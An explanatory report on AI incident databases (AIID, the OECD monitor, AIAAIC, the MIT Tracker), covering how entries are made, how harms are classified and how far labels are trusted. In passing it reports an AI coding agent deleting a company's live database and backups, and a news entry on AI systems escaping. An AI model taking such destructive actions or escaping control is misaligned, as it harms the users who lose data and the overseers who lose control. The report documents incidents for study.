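# What AI Incident Databases Show About the Types of Documented AI Harm

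## What is an AI incident database, and how does an event become an entry?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence system caused, nearly caused, or allegedly caused harm. Entries include self-driving car collisions, wrongful arrests after false face-recognition matches, court filings with invented citations, and scam calls in cloned voices. Transport authorities have long kept similar records so that engineers can learn from accidents they did not see themselves, and the AI Incident Database cites those records as its precedent. But while an aviation authority can require airlines to report, AI incident databases depend on information that is already public, mostly news stories.

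An incident is the event itself, and a report is one document about it, usually a news article. A single incident may have many reports. The databases vary considerably in how they derive incidents from reports, which is one reason their totals differ so much.

### The collections and who runs them

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is meant to make repeat incidents less likely. Collecting began in 2018, according to the database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024), and the database opened to the public in November 2020, according to early posts on its blog. It then belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up for the purpose, now runs it with support from a research institute of the safety-testing group UL. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*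 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the design to computer security, where a shared programme gives each known software vulnerability a standard identifier so that everybody can refer to the same flaw. AIID likewise gives each harmful event a number.

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that AIID held over 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, about four for each incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the highest incident number had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Editors retire numbers when they find duplicates, so this number is not an exact count of incidents, but it should be close.

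The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a different kind of database, in which software finds and sorts the entries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development is an intergovernmental body that also writes widely used principles for AI. Its expert group on AI incidents started the monitor with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the monitor's purpose as tracking incidents in real time and providing evidence to policymakers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in mid-2026, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AIM* list showed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, while another copy of the list from the same week showed about 17,000. The site's subtitle, "Automated media discourse monitor", fairly describes what those numbers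 measure.

A third collection, AIAAIC, takes its name from "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The word "controversies" suggests a scope wider than harm alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that people curate the collection by hand and that it accepts submissions from the public.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label AIID's records by risk, cause and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the Tracker covers 1,600 incidents, all from AIID. The Tracker is therefore not a fourth database, and a finding that appears in both it and AIID has only one source.

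### What counts as an incident

The definitions look alike at first reading and part ways over harm that did not happen.

| Term | What the definition requires | Harm that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | An "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system | Counts, if it was a near harm |
| AIID issue | A harm or near harm that lies in the future or that nobody has yet detected | Counts |
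| OECD incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment | Does not count |
| OECD hazard | The same list of harms, with a plausible path to one of them | Counts |
| AIAAIC incident | A "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Counts, if the event could cause harm |

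AIID's wording covers "alleged" harm, and its editors do not rule on whether a claim is true. A lawsuit alleging that a chatbot caused a death can therefore support an entry before any court has heard the case. The OECD does not verify the news stories in AIM either, though its definition refers to harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" and does not mention allegations.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts a chain of events as near harm only if it could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard was built in. Paeth and colleagues give a real example of near harm in Incident 8, in which Uber's autonomous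 cars ran red lights. Because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, the same event could at most be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. AIID's total of 1,460 incidents therefore includes some events that AIM would class as hazards, so it isn't directly comparable with AIM's total of 9,218.

AIID did not originally have a category for risks without an event. Two years after the launch, submissions that did not meet the incident definition had accumulated in the review queue, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category of "issue" for them. For example, a paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack on a type of model is an issue, which becomes an incident when an attacker uses the method against a real target. Paeth and colleagues expected to align AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, and the two definitions are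 similar as written.

In practice, AIM also counts warnings about AI as hazards. On 13 September 2026 it logged an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. The next day it logged a speech by the UN's human rights chief on unprecedented AI risks. In neither case did a system come close to doing damage. AIID's editors would leave out such material, because their guide excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios by default. AIM's mid-2026 total of 5,312 hazards therefore includes an unknown share of speeches, studies and warnings, and is not a count of near misses in the air-safety sense.

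AIAAIC's definition explicitly requires an incident to be public, which the other two require only in effect. It also requires the event to be sudden, which suits crashes better than harms that develop slowly. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. It is hard to say when that harm began and harder to say when it ended. The OECD's phrase "series of events" and AIID's practice of recording a "traceable episode" both allow for such a case, but neither determines whether to count the scandal as one incident or to count each family separately. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem for the whole field.

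### From submission to incident number in AIID

Anyone can submit a source to AIID by filling in a form with its address, title, author, dates and full text, and choosing whether it describes an incident or an issue. If the source concerns an event already on record, the contributor also enters the existing incident number. AIID encourages people to submit when in doubt, so the editors have to sort the submissions. The site lists two editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who also wrote the current guide.

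Their guide, whose second version dates from 1 October 2026, sets five questions for the editor:

1. Is there a specific event, and not merely a trend or a criticism?
2. Can one identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

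For the third question, the editor applies a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company loses its employees' data through an ordinary security lapse, the loss is not an AI incident, even if the company had gathered the data to train an AI. The fourth question excludes many product failures. A chatbot's invented legal citation is excluded if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but included if it appears in a brief filed with a court, because it then burdens a judge and the other side. A service outage is excluded even if thousands complain, unless it had some consequence worse than the outage itself.

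The editor first searches the existing records for the event. If it is already there, the editor adds any new source, such as a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's findings, to the original incident as a further report. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation, whose notice is filed under the same incident number. If the event is new, the database assigns it a number. An editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts remain unsettled, and records who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The record uses the date of the event, rather than of the news story, wherever the sources allow it.

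The rule that each event gets one number has exceptions. A propaganda campaign and a single deepfake within it can have separate records if each is useful to look up on its own. One number may also cover hundreds of separate harms, so when Mengesha and colleagues tried to count victims, they had to estimate a range for each entry.

The time between event and entry also varies widely. Atherton counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, including one for a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. The batch had a large cluster from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. A jump in new entries may therefore reflect where an editor has been looking, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as rates of harm.

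### From news cluster to entry in AIM

AIM finds events through news coverage instead of relying on people to submit them. A commercial news platform, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those that cover the same event, and tags each group by subject. AIM takes the groups with tags such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car", about 1,000 a day.

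Language models then classify the clusters, using a procedure the OECD has followed since November 2024. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads each cluster's summary and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remaining clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way from its text, and the entry takes the majority label. For example, if a cluster was first classified as an incident but two of its three articles are classified as hazards, the entry becomes a hazard. If no article qualifies as an incident or a hazard, the cluster is dropped.

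Another model, o3-mini, then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster and labels the harm type, severity, country and affected groups. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's standing in its own country. Finally, the software checks for duplicates. It turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing entries with the most similar numbers, and uses o3-mini to decide whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the software creates a new entry.

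AIM's published procedure has no step at which a person reads the articles. This lets AIM cover the world's press every day, but it also means that AIM's total is not directly comparable with AIID's. The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for the number of entries added daily, around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The growth of the total between mid-2026 and mid-September fits the higher figure better. Entries from before November 2024 came from an older machine-learning method, and the OECD is relabelling them, so past years' counts may still change.

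### How one event becomes several entries

News outlets usually cover a serious harm more than once. The first story may be followed months later by articles about a lawsuit, then a hearing, a settlement and an anniversary. AIM's software runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and it adds articles to an entry for four days after the event first registers. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The duplicate check should catch some of these, but a story about a settlement does not much resemble a story about a death, even when the victim is the same.

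Duplicates can also come from a failure of the similarity check, not just from the window. On 12 September 2026, AIM logged "AI Industry Leaders Call for Slowing Advanced AI Development" and "Anthropic and OpenAI Commit to Slowing AI Development for Safety" as separate entries. The two appear to describe one announcement and carry the same date, so the similarity check must have failed.

Composite narratives are a separate problem. These are news stories about a pattern or trend that get recorded as single incidents. For example, AIM's entry for 14 September 2026, "AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Breaches and Escalate Global Cyber Threats", combines several escapes by AI systems with warnings from industry leaders, and AIM labels it an incident. AIM's procedure makes this hard to avoid, because its test is whether a cluster of articles describes harm from AI, and a trend story does. AIM has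 no real equivalent of AIID's first question, whether there is a specific event, because the news platform's cluster is treated as the event. Researchers' demonstrations can be recorded as incidents in the same way. AIM lists as an incident, dated 13 September 2026, a demonstration that AI tools could match voters in the US state of Georgia to their ballots. AIID's guide would normally treat a demonstration without a real exploit as an issue.

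Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or had failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates by hand, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 matches were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite narratives, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. So AIID's human editors also accepted some composites, but on this question the smaller database held more distinct cases than the larger one.

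AIM's counts should not all be reduced by the same factor, because duplication probably varies by subject. Suicides linked to chatbots have drawn many lawsuits and much commentary, so duplicates and trend stories are likely to be common there. A minor robot accident with two days of local coverage probably yields one entry. The researchers had also narrowed the AIM search with preset filters that may have missed cases. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most types. That seems right for totals but helps less with comparisons between types, because a harm that ends in court will generate entries for years, while others will generate few.

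### One event in both databases

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes booking management software for rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists this event as *Incident 1469*. The event easily passes the five questions because it has a date, a named system, a direct causal role for that system and a company that lost its data. According to the title, the database "Was Reportedly Deleted", and the description adds that the agent had been working on a task in a test environment. The record is dated 24 April 2026 and must have entered AIID within about a week, since the incidents numbered from 1471 onwards date from May or later. An early copy of AIID's *PocketOS* page showed one report under the incident, and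 a later copy showed three, including *Report 7311*, an article from a cybersecurity news site. The additional coverage was filed under the same incident.

AIM has at least one entry for the same event, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated 27 April. Its machine-written summary mentions a 30-hour outage and states as fact that the agent misinterpreted a routine task, where AIID adds "reportedly". The software classed the event as an incident rather than a hazard because harm had already occurred. Customers had lost reservations and records, which counts as harm to property and to the communities that relied on the service. AIM would have added articles from the next few days to that entry. If PocketOS sued a year later, AIID's editors would add the complaint to Incident 1469 as another report, while AIM would quite possibly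 count a new incident.

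## How do the databases sort harms into types?

An analyst could correctly file the PocketOS deletion under damage to property, unreliable AI systems, or misread instructions. Damage to property is the harm the company suffered. Unreliability is a risk, meaning a general kind of danger, and the deletion was one instance of it. A misread instruction is a cause. Each taxonomy, or fixed set of categories, sorts incidents by only one or two of these (harm, risk, and cause), so readers cannot compare a percentage from one taxonomy with a percentage from another. For example, a scam with a cloned voice is a financial loss in a count of harms, misuse in a count of risks, and a deliberate human act in a count of causes.

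Specialists disagree about whether the MIT domain taxonomy, one of the two MIT schemes that the Tracker applies to AIID, classifies harms. Sidhu and colleagues separate schemes that classify why an incident occurred from schemes that classify what harm it did, and they put the taxonomy in the second group. Simon Mylius, who built the software that applies the labels, describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) as a taxonomy of risks, and points out that it has no category for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. His description fits the categories better. A robotaxi that kills a pedestrian and one that blocks a junction can both fall under "lack of capability or robustness", so a count by MIT domain doesn't show how many people were hurt.

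### Labels for the harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, worked out its scheme while labelling about 100 AIID incidents by hand. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements for an AI harm:

1. an entity, which may be a person, a company, a place or the natural environment;
2. harm to that entity, or a reasonable probability of harm;
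3. a clear chain of events from the system's behaviour to the harm;
4. an AI system.

The chain-of-events criterion excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. It includes the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the software in Uber's self-driving car struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

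The general framework doesn't define AI, so each user has to supply a definition. For AIID, CSET chose one that excludes rule-based and statistical formulas. AIID includes an incident in which a formula for estimating kidney function understated the risk to African-American patients. Under CSET's definition, the formula is not AI, so the event is not an AI harm. CSET's labeling therefore rules out some incidents that AIID's editors had already accepted.

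Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as a child's distress at a violent video, which nobody can observe directly. The distress may be real even if the child never cries. In the version for AIID, the tangible categories are physical injury (from scraped skin to death), financial loss, and physical damage to objects, infrastructure or nature. The intangible categories are detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to civil liberties, human rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they were fairly frequent in AIID, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. Privacy violations and psychological harm have no category of their own in that version.

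An incident can have several CSET labels. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal drove thousands of households into debt, which is financial loss, and the model used second nationality as a risk factor, which is differential treatment. For tangible harm, annotators also record whether it happened, nearly happened or could happen in future. They don't do this for intangible harm, because AIID's reports often lack the detail and because it is hard to judge whether such harm occurred even with enough detail. For example, in 2020 an automatic camera at a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and people could disagree about whether the fans were harmed or only annoyed.

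The MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity scale builds on CSET's categories. Mylius lists the ten categories it started with. Five are tangible in CSET's sense: physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five are intangible: toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of groups, breaches of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasions of privacy.

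A language model scores every incident in each category from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Scoring is a separate step that uses only a structured list of the reported harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong scores. The scale now has 13 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

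The category totals from this scale overlap because an incident counts in every category in which it did harm. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a high count of negligible physical harm does not mean that many people had minor injuries. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for property is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Because the model rates one incident at a time, the scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

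The OECD's definition of an incident roughly sorts harms into four types: harms to (a) health, (b) critical infrastructure, (c) rights, and (d) property, communities and the environment. Perset and Aranda (2024) explain in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* where less obvious cases belong. Psychological harm comes under (a). Damage to a person's reputation comes under (c), along with hate speech and false information, but damage to a company's reputation comes under (d), as do financial losses. Harm to an election, for example from a manipulated video, may come under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure and under (d) in others.

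Perset and Aranda's paper also has a plainer list of seven types of harm. According to beSpacific, a law and technology blog, they are physical, environmental, economic or financial, reputational, public interest, human rights, and psychological. The OECD has drawn up a framework for reporting incidents directly. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, including the type of harm and its severity.

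AIAAIC sorts harms by who or what they affect. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's records, now more than 2,200, describe impacts on individuals, society, the environment and the providers of AI systems. A more detailed taxonomy, presented in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), extends this with nine top-level categories and 69 subcategories. Abercrombie and colleagues built it because they found existing schemes narrow, often unclear, and written for practitioners and governments. More than 25 volunteers joined the work from June 2023. They tested each draft by separately labelling the same AIAAIC entries and rewriting definitions where their labels differed.

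Abercrombie and colleagues wanted categories that members of the public could use to recognise and report a harm without knowing how the system worked. The harms they have in mind include wrongful arrests, artists' loss of livelihood, teenage addiction to social media, and the strain that data centres put on local water and energy supplies. Addiction would not fit comfortably into any of CSET's AIID categories. A scheme with 69 subcategories has room for it, but many of those subcategories contain very few incidents.

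### Labels for the cause

News reports rarely explain why a system failed, so causes are harder to label than harms. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) therefore records the annotator's confidence. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor start with the system's purpose, which is nearly always clear from a report, then infer the technology and, from that, the technical failure.

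The worked example is AIID's Incident 72. Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator labels the goal "Translation" and looks up other incidents involving translation systems. The annotator then uses those incidents and general technical knowledge to infer the methods ("Neural Network", "Distributional Learning") and then the likely failures ("Distributional Bias", "Limited Training Data"). For each label, the annotator can attach the relevant passage from the report and a comment giving reasons.

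Annotators also mark each label "known" if they are almost certain of it or "potential" if they think it probable. Here "potential" describes only the annotator's confidence in the label, whereas elsewhere in this field "potential harm" means harm that has not happened. Annotators mark some labels "potential" in a large share of cases. In 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed convolutional neural networks, a common technology for recognising images, as known in 47 incidents and potential in 39.

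GMF's list of labels is open, so annotators can add one when a new kind of failure appears. A label may therefore have a low count only because it is recent. Annotators can also record several causes for one incident, such as a bias in the system's data and the opaque workings that prevent anyone from diagnosing it. The scheme suits misuse less well. In a deepfake scam, the software does what the scammer wants, and the nearest of GMF's common failure labels is probably "Unsafe Exposure or Access".

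The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that earlier authors had described. By March 2025 Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications. They could not fit these into a single scheme, because some were broad causes ("Humans create dangerous AI by mistake") and others were specific hazards ("Noisy Training Data"). They therefore made two taxonomies, one for causes and one for domains. The causal taxonomy has three fields:

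- **Entity:** whether a human, an AI system or something else is the main cause.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional), an unexpected one (unintentional), or unclear (other).
- **Timing:** whether the risk arose before deployment, after it, or at no clear time.

An incident labeled "intentional" is not necessarily a case of misuse. In 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed labels that a model had assigned to 988 incidents. It labeled 416 of them intentional, but across all 988 it labeled the main cause as human in only 281 and "other" in 8. At least 127 intentional incidents must therefore have AI labeled as the main cause. Some of these may involve an AI that someone programmed to act deceptively or show bias, which is the page's example of an intentional risk. The timing labels barely separate the incidents, since 958 of the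 988 were post-deployment.

### The MIT domains

The domain taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, is the most detailed of the schemes that cover AIID widely. AIID's own pages still list 23 subdomains, leaving out the recently added one on multi-agent risks.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; 1.2 Exposure to toxic content; 1.3 Unequal performance across groups |
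| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Leaking or inferring sensitive information; 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information; 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
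| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 Concentration of power and benefits; 6.2 Inequality and poorer jobs; 6.3 Devaluation of human effort; 6.4 Competitive dynamics; 6.5 Governance failure; 6.6 Environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals against human goals; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities; 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 Lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 Multi-agent risks |

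These categories came from documents about what might go wrong, whereas CSET drew its categories from incidents. Some subdomains, such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", describe conditions that make harm more likely rather than events, so news stories about a particular victim will seldom be classified under them. An empty subdomain may therefore mean either that the risk has not materialised or only that it does not take the form of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past events as an open problem.

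### Where misuse, errors, bias and hallucination go

Public discussion mostly uses plainer terms, such as "misuse" for harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. Misuse corresponds closely, but not exactly, to domain 4. Subdomain 4.2 includes the development and use of weapons, so a state's lawful use of an autonomous weapon would count as misuse. Subdomain 4.3 includes plagiarism by students. Some deliberate harm may also be classified outside domain 4. The definition of 1.2 mentions child sexual abuse material, and that of 4.3 mentions humiliating or sexual imagery, so an incident in which someone makes such material with an image generator could fall under either.

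Errors fall mainly under subdomain 7.3, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably, such as a car that misses a stop sign or a medical tool that misreads a scan. Domain 7 also covers other problems, such as dangerous capabilities, so its total is slightly larger than the total for errors.

Bias falls mainly under 1.1, for unequal treatment of groups, and 1.3, for systems that work better for some groups than for others. The total for domain 1 would overstate the number of bias cases, because 1.2 covers toxic content of all kinds, including a chatbot's encouragement to do something dangerous. Bias can also be hard to tell from error in a single case. Suppose police arrest a Black man after a false face-recognition match. The case belongs under 1.3 if the system makes more such mistakes with Black faces, but one wrong match isn't enough evidence of that. A coder who sees only the report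 of the arrest could just as well classify it as an error under 7.3.

Hallucination, or false output that a generative model presents as fact, has no subdomain of its own. It fits most obviously under 3.1, which covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". It also fits under 7.3, because it is a failure to perform reliably. If the harm happened because someone trusted the output without checking it, 5.1 fits too, since it covers overreliance and inappropriate use in critical situations.

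The word "inadvertently" also excludes most deliberate falsehoods from 3.1. A fake video made to swing an election goes under misuse, in 4.1, so the misinformation domain leaves out much of what newspapers call AI misinformation. CSET's scheme classes the same video as detrimental content, perhaps with harm to democratic norms. Perset and Aranda place misinformation and disinformation under breaches of rights. Three reports using these different schemes could therefore give very different figures for false information, even if they agreed about what happened in every incident.

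### One court case under every scheme

In Roberto Mata's injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca, one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers had ChatGPT write them and filed those too, according to a summary quoted in Willison's *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and required them to send letters to their client and to judges. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's list of such rulings, records ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law for this lawsuit.

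The AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* page lists 58 reports on the case but gives labels only from the MIT taxonomies. The other labels in the table follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Question | Labels for Mata v. Avianca |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm? | Tangible: financial loss. Intangible: detrimental content |
| Tracker severity scale | What harm, and how bad? | Financial loss, probably at a low level; perhaps epistemic harm |
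| OECD | What harm? | Economic, under (d); reputational, under (c); perhaps public interest |
| AIAAIC | Who bears the effects? | Individuals (the lawyers and their client); society (the court); perhaps the provider |
| GMF | What failed technically? | Goal: chatbot. Technology: transformer. Failure: misinformation generation hazard |
| MIT causal | What caused it, and when? | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (actual labels) |
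| MIT domain | What kind of risk? | 3.1 False or misleading information (actual label) |

The case meets CSET's four conditions. The lawyers lost money, ChatGPT is an AI system, and they would not have been fined without the decisions it invented. Hoffmann and Frase allow for this sequence, in which an intangible harm such as misinformation leads to legal action and then to a fine. In GMF, an annotator could mark "chatbot" and "transformer" (the type of neural network behind ChatGPT) as "known". "Misinformation Generation Hazard" also seems certain enough to be "known", but any explanation of why the model invented these particular decisions would be "potential" at best.

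The labels AIID does have are the most debatable. Naming "AI" as the main cause makes sense if the important event was the chatbot inventing the cases. But lawyers have a duty to check citations, and these lawyers returned to the same chatbot when the court became suspicious. If their conduct mattered more, a human was the main cause and the right subdomain is 5.1. AIID's list of parties has the same ambiguity, since it names Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca both as people who deployed the system and as people it harmed.

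### What one label per incident does to the totals

The model assigns each AIID incident only one MIT domain label, even when several fit. Mata v. Avianca is counted under misinformation but not under system failures or overreliance, although it is a reasonable example of all three. One case hardly affects the totals, but courts, newspapers and companies have all published hallucinated material. If the model labels these cases the same way each time, that choice moves a whole group of incidents from one total to another.

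Labelling a few of the incidents on the AIID page differently would change the ranking, even with no new incidents or corrected facts. Among the 988 labelled incidents, domain 4 (misuse) came first with 283, domain 7 (system failures) had 261, and domain 3 (misinformation) had 109. If the model had put 23 of those 109 under 7.3 instead, system failures would have come first. If it had put 40 of them under 5.1, domain 5 (human-computer interaction) would have at least doubled, because domains 5 and 6 together had no more than 40.

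CSET's scheme and the severity scale both allow several labels per incident, which avoids having to choose only one. But the same incident can then count as both an error and bias, so the categories' shares may not add up to 100%. Readers tend to want a pie chart, which requires one label per incident. For hallucination in particular, a separate tag alongside the domain label would be more useful than either approach, because readers could count all the cases regardless of which domain the model had assigned.

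### Several taxonomies or one?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has never adopted an official taxonomy. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, AIID's announcement of an early version of CSET's scheme, says this is because reasonable people will differ over how to classify the same incident. Outside groups contribute the taxonomies and remain responsible for them, according to AIID's *List of taxonomies*.

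Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement by contrasting taxonomies with definitions. A legal definition of "incident" determines who must report what, so conflicting definitions cause trouble and someone eventually has to reconcile them. Taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. An engineer working on translation software can use GMF to find earlier failures of similar systems, while a legislator interested in injuries needs the CSET categories or the severity scale. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* goes beyond types of harm, returning to AIID's records to study how the use of AI leads to harm in practice.

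The databases are also too small for a single scheme that answers every question. Crossing CSET's six AIID categories with the 24 MIT subdomains gives 144 combinations, and dividing those by whether the cause was human or AI and whether the outcome was intentional gives 576. AIID's 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 would average between two and three per combination, too few to say anything about most of them.

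The objection is that results from different classifications are hard to combine. Slattery and colleagues found that existing classifications use the same words, such as "privacy", for different concepts. The schemes on AIID's records have this problem too. A count of privacy incidents could cover MIT's subdomain 2.1 (the leaking or inference of personal data), all of domain 2 (which adds attacks on AI systems), or the severity scale's category for privacy infringement, which can apply to an incident from any domain. CSET's AIID version has no category for privacy infringement, so a search there would find nothing. Hoffmann and Frase warn that analyses of different data sources may lead to recommendations that nobody can compare or whose differences nobody can explain.

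They propose a shared framework that each group adapts and documents, so that others can match one set of categories to another. The Tracker's severity scale is a working example, since most of its categories correspond to CSET's. No such mapping exists between the MIT domains and the OECD's harm types, and one would be hard to build because a risk such as 7.3 can lead to almost any harm on the OECD's list.

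Classification schemes also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories keeps them useful, but the results can't be compared with earlier years unless somebody relabels the old records. Mylius sees this as a main reason to use a language model to classify incidents, since it can apply a new scheme to the whole database at once.

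People can't relabel incidents on that scale. At CSET, two annotators classified each incident independently and others reviewed the results, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then ended the work. Those incidents make up about a fifth of AIID as of mid-2026, and they include none that editors added after the work ended. Pittaras and McGregor had applied GMF to roughly the first 12% of the database when they described it. The most common goals on the GMF page are still autonomous driving and face recognition, followed by chatbots. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that AIID's taxonomy fields were filled in inconsistently and that most reports had none.

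Partial coverage is a more serious problem than the use of several taxonomies. Readers can check which taxonomy a percentage comes from, but they can't use CSET's labels to describe AIID in 2026 because the labels cover only part of the database. Even the MIT labels on AIID's own site cover only 988 incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the Tracker's site has labels for the whole database, all assigned by a language model.

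## How far can the labels be trusted?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model because people cannot label incidents fast enough. Between May and July 2026, AIID added about as many incident numbers as CSET's annotators had labelled in a typical year. Mylius expected reports to increase further as more AI systems came into use.

His original tool, from April 2025, sent each incident to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet twice:

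1. In the first call, the model summarised all the reports, listed the harms they described, and chose a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels.
2. In the second call, it rated the severity of the listed harms.

The tool also stored a short reason for every decision, so people could trace a wrong label. Because the second call used only the list of harms, it could not correct a mistake in that list.

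One likely mistake is treating an allegation as a fact. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to list the responses to AI incidents described in news articles. A second model checked 375 of GPT-5-mini's statements against the articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or an attribution. If the Tracker's model does the same, it will give an alleged injury the same severity rating as a confirmed one.

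Spot checks by Mylius in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings one or two points away from those a human would give. Differences were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones. A few incidents had much wider gaps, in some cases because the reports were thin or inconsistent.

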